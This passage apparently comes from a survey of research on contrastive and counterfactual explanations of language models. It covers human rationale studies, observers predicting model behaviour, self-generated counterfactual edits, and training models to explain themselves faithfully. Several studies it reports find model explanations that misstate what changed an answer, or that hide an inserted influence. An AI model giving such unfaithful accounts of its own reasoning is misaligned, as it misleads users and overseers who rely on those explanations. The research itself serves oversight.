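Tests with planted cues measure whether a method finds the right word, but not whether its explanations help readers understand the model better. To study this, researchers have asked people to write contrastive explanations and compared them with a model's. They have also shown people a model's explanations and measured how well those people could then predict the model's output.

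### Contrasts that people write

The case for contrastive explanations rests largely on the claim that people explain things this way. Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) tested this in a small pilot study in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*. Ten people answered 100 common-sense questions, each with two possible answers, and explained their reasoning in any form they liked. In a typical question, somebody with a bag of peanuts and raisins wants a sweeter snack, and the reader has to decide which they ate. A contrastive explanation would be that peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet. People explicitly contrasted the two answers in 76% of the questions from Winogrande, a collection of sentences with a blank to fill, and in 64% of those from PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. However, they were shown both answers, which probably encouraged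 them to compare the two.

Eberle and colleagues studied how people explain a label, using 100 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. In one task, people marked the words that explained why a biography describes, say, a surgeon. In the other, they marked the words that explained why it describes a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people did each task for each biography, and the researchers kept the words that most of them had marked.

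The contrastive rationales averaged 4 words and the ordinary ones averaged 8. One biography describes a surgeon who trained in facial plastic surgery and in head and neck surgery. People marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" (the treatment of ears, noses and throats) when answering the ordinary question but not the contrastive one. Leaving out the medical degree makes sense if the foil is another occupation that requires one.

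The instructions probably account for some of the difference in length. Eberle and colleagues told people in the contrastive task to leave out words that fit the foil. They also ran a trial round for this task and dropped anyone who didn't follow the guidelines or who agreed too little with the others. The shorter rationales therefore show that people can explain contrastively on request, but not that they would do it unprompted.

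The two tasks led people to choose similar words. Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between the two tasks ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the occupation, about the same as agreement between people doing the same task. It was highest for dentists, whose biographies all contained an obvious word such as "dental", and lowest for physicians, because only half of their biographies mentioned "medical" or "medicine".

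Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. However, the guidelines for the ordinary question listed all five occupations and asked for words related to the given one, not generic words. Some people may therefore have had the other four occupations in mind as foils, although "medical degree" suggests that they did not always leave out words that the occupations share.

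### How well model explanations match people's

If people explain contrastively, their explanations should resemble a model's contrastive explanations more than its non-contrastive ones. Eberle and colleagues tested this with three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, and with three attribution methods: layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient times input and the gradient norm. They compared each human rationale with the model's highest-scoring words, taking as many words as people had marked. With relevance propagation and the medium-sized models, contrastive and non-contrastive model explanations matched both kinds of human rationale about equally well overall, and the kappa values differed by at most 0.06.

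This comparison cannot show whether contrastive explanations are more selective, because it fixes the number of words in advance. It shows only that the foil made little difference to which words ranked highest.

The next table gives the rank correlation between each model's contrastive and ordinary scores, where 1 means the same ranking. Each range covers the three sizes of the model. The second dataset contains encyclopedia articles about animals.

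| Model | Medical occupations (5 labels) | Classes of animal (8 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

For RoBERTa on two sentiment datasets, where the only foil is the opposite label, the correlation was above 0.99, which fits the algebra for two labels. Its explanations agreed moderately with people's rationales on these datasets, with kappas of 0.46 and 0.41.

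T5 has the lowest correlations for the biographies. Unlike the other two models, it generates its label as text, choosing from its whole vocabulary. The logit of "nurse" may largely reflect whatever makes any occupation a suitable next word, and subtracting the logit of "surgeon" would remove that part. Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations are particularly useful for models that generate text.

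Contrast also made more difference when a model was less certain of its label, especially for RoBERTa. Users may be most likely to ask about the other label in these cases. In one nurse's biography, the highest-scoring word changed from "worked" to "abortion" when the explanation was contrastive.

The limitation Eberle and colleagues discuss most is that their datasets have few labels, which are often very different from one another. Dentists and psychologists have so little in common that nearly any good reason for "dentist" is also a reason against "psychologist". A dataset with hundreds of closely related labels might give a different result. The texts were also all in English. The people who marked words already knew the label, so their rationales may not show how they would have chosen it. The researchers also didn't show the models' explanations to anyone, so they measured how similar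 the explanations were to people's, but not whether people could use them.

People never marked gendered words, but the attribution methods sometimes ranked such words among the five most important, particularly for GPT-2. A faithful explanation of GPT-2 may therefore have to differ from people's rationales.

### Predicting GPT-2's choice

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's output. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning the beginning of a sentence, two possible next words and an explanation that coloured the sentence's words by their scores. The students guessed which of the two words GPT-2 had preferred and said whether the explanation was useful.

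The study used 20 pairs of words. Half came from BLiMP, such as "herself" and "himself", and half were words that GPT-2 often confuses, such as "wine" and "grape". Each student worked on ten pairs and judged 40 sentences in a row for each pair, for a total of 4,000 judgements across all students. The kind of explanation shown was chosen at random for each pair. GPT-2 had predicted the correct word in exactly half of the sentences, so a student who always chose the correct word would have been right 50% of the time.

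| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | not asked |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for both methods. The percentages imply 800 judgements per row, so the gain was 13 more correct guesses for gradient times input and 12 more for erasure.

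Yin and Neubig call the improvement significant. Their statistical model, which accounts for differences between students and between word pairs, estimates it at 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold. A simpler calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a p-value of about 0.36, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. The judgements were not fully independent, because each student judged 40 sentences in a row with the same word pair and the same kind of explanation. The study is therefore weak evidence that contrastive explanations help people predict GPT-2's output, and any benefit is probably small.

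In the table, the improvement comes mainly from sentences that GPT-2 got wrong. This would be valuable, because users most need help anticipating mistakes, but an accuracy of 52.3% is hardly better than guessing. The statistical model in the paper's appendix also contradicts this pattern, estimating a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and a loss of 1 point when it was wrong.

Contrast raised the students' ratings of erasure much more than their accuracy. The share of explanations they rated useful rose from 46.5% to 64.9%, while their accuracy rose by 1.5 points. With contrastive erasure, they guessed correctly in 70.5% of the cases where they found the explanation useful and in 53.7% of the others. They may have recognised which explanations helped, but they may also have given better ratings when the sentence was easy.

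The students made most of their mistakes on sentences where no word favoured either option. The hardest pairs were "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green". An explanation that can only highlight words in the sentence is unlikely to help much in such cases.

The task should have suited contrastive explanations, because the students always had to choose between the fact and the foil, the same two options that the explanation compared. They also saw an explanation of the prediction they were guessing, so the study doesn't show whether they learned anything that would help them with a new sentence.

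### Rating contrasts that a model writes

Readers of word scores have to work out why a word matters. Paranjape and colleagues instead had a language model, T5, write the contrast as a sentence by filling in templates such as "P are ... while Q are ...", where P and Q are the two possible answers. They based the templates on patterns in people's explanations. Another language model, GPT2-XL, then chose an answer using the question and the completed sentences.

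Crowd workers rated some of these sentences alongside explanations from self-talk, an earlier method in which a language model generates questions, such as "What are the properties of a menudo?", and answers to them. The table gives the percentage of explanations with each quality.

| | Winogrande: self-talk | Winogrande: contrastive | PIQA: self-talk | PIQA: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 70.4% | 73.1% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
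| Factually correct | 40.8% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 39.4% |
| Helpful | 22.5% | 42.8% | 27.7% | 32.8% |

Paranjape and colleagues write that people overwhelmingly preferred the contrastive explanations, but the preference was that strong only for helpfulness on Winogrande. The sample also favoured their method, because it came from questions that GPT2-XL answered correctly with the contrastive explanations and wrongly with no explanation. Self-talk lacks a foil, but it also differs from the templates in other ways, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of contrast. People judged fewer than half of the contrastive explanations factually correct.

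One advantage of contrastive sentences is that researchers can reverse them by swapping the two answers. For example, "peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet" becomes "raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet", which should make peanuts the better answer for someone who wants a sweet snack. Crowd workers agreed that the reversed sentence favoured the other answer in 66.9% of cases on Winogrande and 59.4% on PIQA.

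GPT2-XL was less sensitive to the reversal. The next table gives its accuracy without further training, when the largest version of T5 wrote the explanations.

| | Winogrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Contrastive explanation | 60.3% | 73.4% |
| Reversed explanation | 57.6% | 69.5% |

Reversed explanations kept at least half of the improvement over no explanation on both datasets. GPT2-XL made some use of the contrast, since reversing it lowered accuracy, but much of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the additional words about the topic. A person who reads that raisins are sweet would naturally take this as the reason for the answer, but GPT2-XL might have given the same answer even if the explanation had been reversed.

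### Reading intentions into highlighted words

Readers can misunderstand even a strictly faithful explanation. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who see highlighted words also infer why the model highlighted them. They may assume that the model summarised the text and then judged the summary, or that it made a decision and then picked out supporting evidence. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers attributed emotions and intentions even to simple animated shapes.

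The argument focuses on systems in which a selector chooses some words from the text, called a highlight, and a predictor outputs a label using only those words. Researchers had called such highlights faithful because the predictor has no access to anything else. But Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. If the selector has learned that "Iran" is a sign of a negative review, it can pass "disappointed" to the predictor, which then outputs "negative". A reader would think the system had given too much weight to a mild complaint, when changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the label.

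A selector could also communicate the label through the positions of the words it highlights. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict a system's label from the positions alone. On news articles with four topics, its accuracy was between 35% and 42% for three such systems, compared with 25% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design of these systems rules it out.

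Making highlights more convincing would not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unethical to aim for plausibility, because users want to understand a decision rather than be persuaded that it is right. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly describes people's tendency to attribute intentions as both useful and risky, since it can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

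Jacovi and Goldberg suggest changing the order of the steps. The model first labels the whole text, then a selector highlights some words, and finally the model labels those words alone to check that the label stays the same. Readers can then correctly treat the highlighted words as evidence for the label. However, those words may not be the main reason for the original decision, because other parts of the text may support the label just as well.

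### When the reader assumes a different foil

If an explanation doesn't name its foil, readers may assume a different one. Suppose a method explains why a classifier labelled Dr. Ismaili's biography "dentist" rather than "accountant" by highlighting the mention of a medical centre. A reader who was wondering why the label wasn't "surgeon" might wrongly conclude that the classifier associates medical centres with dentists more than with surgeons, even though the explanation is correct for "accountant".

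Jacovi and Goldberg point out that methods without an explicit foil still have an implicit one. LIME, a popular attribution method, fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text. Its foil is in effect the whole collection of copies, which few users would guess, and many of the copies may not be normal language.

One solution, which Jacovi and Goldberg propose, is to let the user choose the foil and highlight the words that seem to support it. The model then labels those words alone. If the label isn't the foil, the user learns that the model doesn't treat those words as enough evidence for the foil. If it is, the procedure searches for the fewest additional words that change the label back to the fact.

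Jacovi and Goldberg applied an automatic version of the procedure to a news report about a software flaw in Siemens mobile phones, which a classifier had wrongly labelled "science and technology" instead of "business". When the headline was removed, the classifier labelled the report "business". Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the label to "science and technology". A developer can see from this which words to investigate, but Jacovi and Goldberg did not test whether users find the procedure helpful.

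Another solution is to predict the user's foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried this in an experiment in which 628 people chose suitable exercises. One group had no help from AI, and another received recommendations with ordinary explanations. Three more groups received contrastive explanations, which differed only in their foil and timing:

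- One group's foil was the choice that a separate model predicted an average person would make.
- Another group's foil was a random alternative.
- The last group made a choice first, and this became the foil.

People who saw explanations with the predicted foil improved their own decision-making more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. They also learned more than the group with random foils, but this difference was only marginally significant. People who were asked for their own choice first had similar learning and accuracy, but felt less competent and less independent.

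This is better evidence for the value of contrast than the small gain in Yin and Neubig's study, and it suggests that a reasonable guess at the foil can be good enough. However, the experiment measured how well people learned to choose exercises, not how well they understood the AI. A language model wrote the explanations and added common-sense knowledge, so people could learn from the explanations even if these didn't accurately describe how the AI reached its recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues also studied only short-term learning.

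### Confidence and accuracy

A stricter test of whether people understand a model is to have them predict its answers to new questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user would expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", the explanation has given the user a wrong idea of the model.

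In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran such a test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. They did this with and without seeing GPT-4's explanation of the original answer. These explanations were not contrastive, but the changed questions tested whether people could use them to predict what would change the answer.

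With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer predicted that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a persuasive detail did not determine the model's answer.

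A rise in confidence without a similar rise in accuracy is a reason for concern, because people may then trust their predictions too much.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models to make the predictions instead. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 points and a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison is rough because the language models also judged explanations from two models other than GPT-4. Even on the questions that people had answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A language model may also predict the answer without using the explanation, a problem named in the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

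Newer models don't necessarily give more useful explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two Qwen models helped five other language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, make predictions. The explanations did not improve the predictions. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves better helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The experiment did not test whether people would also be misled.

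People may also get more from the evidence behind an answer than from an explanation of it. Sun compared ordinary explanations of an AI system's advice, explanations of its uncertainty, and a plain number for its uncertainty. In all three conditions, participants found the underlying evidence the most useful source, whether or not the advice was correct. They found the explanations most helpful when the advice was correct or the system was very confident. Participants who said they relied more on the system also used its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. This association doesn't show whether the explanations increased reliance or whether people who already relied on the system were more inclined to read them.

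## Asking a model for its own contrast or counterfactual

A conversational language model can write explanations of its own predictions, without an outside editor or the access to hidden representations that natural language autoencoders need. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease. When a clinician asks what would need to be different for the model to predict low risk, it replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough.

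That reply is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, so the clinician can test it:

1. Ask the model for a prediction, which is the fact.
2. Ask it to edit the input so that it would have given the foil instead.
3. Give it the edited input in a new conversation and see whether it outputs the foil.

The model makes its second prediction in a new conversation because seeing the first could influence it. MiCE runs the classifier on every edit it considers, but a model asked for its own counterfactual has to propose an edit without testing it.

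Madsen, Chandar and Reddy introduced these self-generated counterfactuals in *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* (2024), and Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar studied them further in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025). Both studies focused on the flip rate rather than minimality, which is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody knows the smallest edit that would work.

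### Edits that go too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues solved this problem by using tasks so small that they could ask each model about every possible input. In the income task, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age (80 values) and education (24 levels), which makes 1,920 possible people. The other tasks were to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 possible houses) and whether a patient has heart disease (1,936 possible patients). With a model's answer for every input, the researchers could take any input and look up the nearest one that received the other answer.

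They measured the distance between two inputs by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over all features. The excess distance is then

d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest input that yields the foil)

For example, DeepSeek-R1 70B predicted that a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors costs more than $1.5 million. Asked for a house that it would price below that, it proposed one with 2,000 square feet, one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. As a fraction of each feature's range, the area changed by 0.63 (6,000 out of 9,500 square feet), the bathrooms by 0.67, the floors by 0.33 and the bedrooms by 0. The distance is the average of these, 0.41. Suppose the model does price the new house below $1.5 million, but the smallest edit that would have achieved this was reducing the original's area to 7,000 square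 feet. That edit has a distance of 0.03, so the excess distance is 0.38, more than a third of the greatest possible distance.

The researchers first asked seven models for any edit that would change the prediction. They then asked separately for the smallest such edit, explaining how they would measure distance. The table gives averages over the seven models. Excess distance counts only edits that changed the prediction.

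| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit: flip rate | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Any edit: excess distance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Smallest edit: flip rate | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Smallest edit: excess distance | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

When the models were allowed to make an edit of any size, they nearly always changed their prediction, but their edits were much larger than necessary. When asked for a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest one possible in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost any model would predict a high price for that house, so the edit reveals very little about o3.

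When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, most edits no longer changed the prediction. The few that did were close to the smallest possible, but partly because a tiny edit can work only if the input is already near the point where the prediction changes. On average, the models found the exact smallest edit 15% of the time, and no model found it more than 32% of the time on any task.

Edits that fall short are more harmful than edits that go too far, which do at least change the model's answer. An edit that falls short gives the clinician the false impression that a small drop in blood pressure would have changed the prediction.

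### Why the models miss

The wording of the request made little difference. Mayne and colleagues tried 20 versions of each request with Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, and none led to edits that were both small and effective. Under each of three other measures of distance they tried, Llama's flip rate was 100% when it was asked for any edit and between 11% and 13% when it was asked for the smallest edit.

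A model's edits might also fail because its predictions are unstable. To test this, the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways. Llama's predictions varied across wordings only in a narrow band of ages and education levels, and 91.4% of its failed edits would have failed under all 50 wordings.

Trouble with the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation either. When the models had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time. The other four models were right only 58% to 72% of the time, so arithmetic may have limited their performance.

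DeepSeek-R1 70B writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 30 randomly chosen cases, this reasoning covered what makes houses expensive but never what the model itself would predict for the new house. Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer for at least five candidate houses. Its flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of its predictions about itself seemed to be wrong. The researchers point out that the usual training methods never reward a model for predicting how it would respond in a separate conversation.

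Newer models have since replaced all seven, so these percentages are out of date. The more capable models in the study did not do clearly better than the others, but that is weak evidence of how current models would do. A developer could also avoid the problem by letting the model test its edits in separate conversations before it replies. Any accuracy would then come from the testing, as it does with an outside editor, and not from the model's ability to predict its own behavior.

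### Larger models and ordinary text

In a later paper, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models did clearly better. They tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences, with instructions to change as little as possible. The flip rate rose with model size (a correlation of 0.87), by about 12 percentage points for each doubling.

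This does not contradict the results on houses and patients. The smallest model in the earlier study had 27 billion parameters, so that study had no really weak models to compare. The tasks also differ in what counts as a small edit. Replacing "terrible" with "great" changes only one word of a review but moves it a long way from negative towards positive. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained and note that this does not show whether a smaller edit would have worked.

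Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as the rationale (correlation with size: 0.78). Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that larger models are better at judging and rewriting reviews in general. If so, their edits would also change other models' labels, as iFlip's edits for BERT changed RoBERTa's. Testing each model's edits on the other nine would show how much of the flip rate is specific to the model that wrote them.

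The study also compared ways of asking, one of which required the model to name the key reasons for its prediction and then edit the corresponding parts of the text. These edits were smaller and matched people's rationales better, but they changed the prediction less often. Readers would probably find these explanations more convincing, although they were less accurate about what would change the model's answer.

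### Supplying what the model said was missing

Models also give contrastive explanations without proposing any edit. When asked why it rejected a candidate, a model often names something missing from the candidate's description. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests such reasons by adding the missing fact and asking the question again.

One question asked whether the director of *The Hole* or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Given short descriptions of six films, Llama-3.1-8B correctly picked out *Nootrukku Nooru* as one of the two in the question. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the description didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that description saying that the director died in 2010. The sentence was false, but the model's explanation had cited only the absence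 of this information. In a new conversation, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the added sentence.

The switch supports the stated reason but also shows how incomplete that reason was. A much better reason to reject *The Hole in the Wall* would have been that the question wasn't about it.

Adding any sentence to a film's description might affect the model's choice, so the test needs controls. Rastogi also added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, to the rejected film's description. Rastogi then added the missing fact and the football sentence, one at a time, to the description of a film the model had never mentioned. In this example, the choice changed only when the missing fact was added to the rejected film's description.

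The table gives the results for six models in three experiments. "25 to 7" means the model chose the edited candidate only under the first condition in 25 cases, and only under the second in 7. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Comparison | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
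|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected candidate | 25 to 7* | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5* |
| Missing fact, added to the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | 51 to 25* |
| Irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

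In the first experiment, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, by 18 cases out of about 380, or roughly 5%. The stated reasons could still be true despite this small effect, because the chosen candidate may remain the better one even after the objection to the other is removed.

The result with the strongest statistical support is that the irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more when it was in the rejected candidate's description than in an unmentioned candidate's. The rejected candidate is probably the model's second choice, so almost any change to its description can change which candidate the model picks. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a researcher could easily mistake this effect for evidence that the stated reason mattered.

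The missing facts also differed from the irrelevant sentences in how they fitted their descriptions. In the one-third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the missing fact's advantage in the first experiment fell from 3.6:1 to 2:1 and was no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that it remains unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

When a model rejected a candidate and named a specific fact as missing, the candidate's description contained that fact about 32% of the time.

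### Explanations that help an observer

An explanation can be useful even if the model can't say exactly what would change its answer. Hong and Roth tested this by having volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had proposed this kind of test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They called the property it measures counterfactual simulatability, and found that observers' predictions were often wrong.

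One difficulty is that the related question may depend on something the explanation doesn't cover. In an example from that study, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The observer then has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction is little evidence against the explanation.

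Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided this by using descriptions of patients, employees and others that differed in at most two features. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other language models acted as observers and predicted the answers to 7,000 related questions, with and without the explanations. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

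gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of 100% would mean the observers were always right.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The gain was only 6% for moral dilemmas but 43% for predicting diabetes. Randomness in the models' answers explains some, but not most, of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

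These gains might come from general information about the task that any sensible explanation would contain. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
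| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict it more than another model's explanations did, which suggests that they contain some information specific to that model. But the other model's explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so observers mostly learned how a competent model would approach the question.

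Some explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

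### How both results can be true

Self-generated counterfactuals often fail, but explanations still help observers. These results are compatible because the tests require different degrees of precision.

Suppose a model predicts high risk for anyone over 55 whose blood pressure is above 125, and it explains its prediction for the 60-year-old man by referring to his age and blood pressure. An observer can use the explanation to predict that the model would rate a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 115 as low risk, even though the explanation doesn't include the cutoffs of 55 and 125.

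If a clinician then asks for the smallest change in blood pressure that would give a low-risk prediction, the model has to locate the threshold. A reply of 130 is wrong and a reply of 110 goes too far, though both correctly identify blood pressure as important. The 2026 study would have detected such mistakes poorly, because it grouped numbers such as age and blood pressure into broad categories.

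Observers also face a lower standard for success, since they only have to do better than they would without the explanation and can do so by learning things that are true of most models, whereas an edit has to change the prediction of the particular model that wrote it. A model's explanation can therefore give a clinician some help in forming a general idea of what the model uses, but the clinician should test any specific number before relying on it.

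### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers can also make the change themselves and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this insertion test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained an editor to insert words that change a model's prediction. If the explanation of the new prediction doesn't reflect the inserted words, it has left out something that changed the prediction.

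In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to choose whether this was to be helpful or to take credit. It chooses "to be helpful". If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it chooses "to take credit". Only that word changed, so any faithful answer to "why take credit rather than be helpful?" must include it. An explanation that only describes Jordan as a generous colleague is unfaithful.

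The original test considers only insertions that changed the prediction, so a model could pass by repeating every word of the input in its explanation. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) fixed this in *The Probabilities Also Matter* by also including insertions that did not change the prediction and calculating the correlation between a word's influence on the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it. In a simpler version from 2025, a word counts as influential only if it changed the prediction.

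Suppose 100 insertions change the prediction and 100 do not. If the explanations mention 60 of the first hundred and 20 of the second, the correlation in the simpler version is

(60 × 80 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 100 × 80 × 120) = 0.41

A model that mentioned every inserted word would pass the original test but get no credit here, because its explanations wouldn't distinguish words that mattered from words that didn't.

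Cheah and colleagues detect mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, so they miss paraphrases such as "without telling anyone". The search can also count an explanation that repeats the word without presenting it as a reason. And an explanation may include the effect of one odd word but omit the ordinary considerations that mattered more.

### Training models to explain themselves

The same word may change one model's answer but not another's, so no dataset can list the correct explanations for every model. The training data therefore has to come from the model's own behaviour.

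Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed the words of a text one at a time to find the one that mattered most to the model's prediction. They used these words to write training examples in three styles, in which the model names the word, blanks it out, or replaces it so that the prediction changes. They trained two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, on one style at a time. The table shows how often the 13B model's explanations changed its prediction of whether a short social media post was positive or negative.

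| Style | Before training | After training in the same style |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blanking it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replacing it | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The first two rates are low partly because removing a single word often can't change the prediction, whichever word the model chooses. Even in the training examples, removing the most important word changed the prediction only about 30% of the time.

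The improvement carried over from one explanation style to another. For example, training the model to name important words also made it better at replacing them, although the two tasks require quite different answers. The improvement carried over less reliably to new subjects. Models trained to name important words in posts about feelings also improved on news topics and sentence inference, but training in the other two styles helped little there. Training sometimes made explanations worse even on the task it used. For example, the 13B model's score for replacing a word in sentence inference fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

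Cheah and colleagues used the insertion test to reward models when an explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. For randomly chosen words, the correlation between influence and mention rose to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

They also trained separate copies to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. These copies became fairly accurate, but when asked to explain an answer, they often wrote that the word had not affected it, so training a model to detect an influence does not ensure that its explanations will mention it.

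The ability to disclose influences hardly carried over to a different kind of insertion. After training on random words, Llama had a correlation of 0.18 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The results for training on hints themselves are harder to judge because the paper reports the same two scores (0.664 and 0.607) for both training methods, which may be a mistake.

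Training also changes a model's answers, but Cheah and colleagues labeled the influential words only once, before training began. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's answers changing to fit those original labels.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that explanations can keep up with such changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question, were removed. All the training examples described the model's behaviour before training. A second part of the training discouraged the model from changing its ordinary answers, but some changed anyway. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals). Without the second part of the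 training, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

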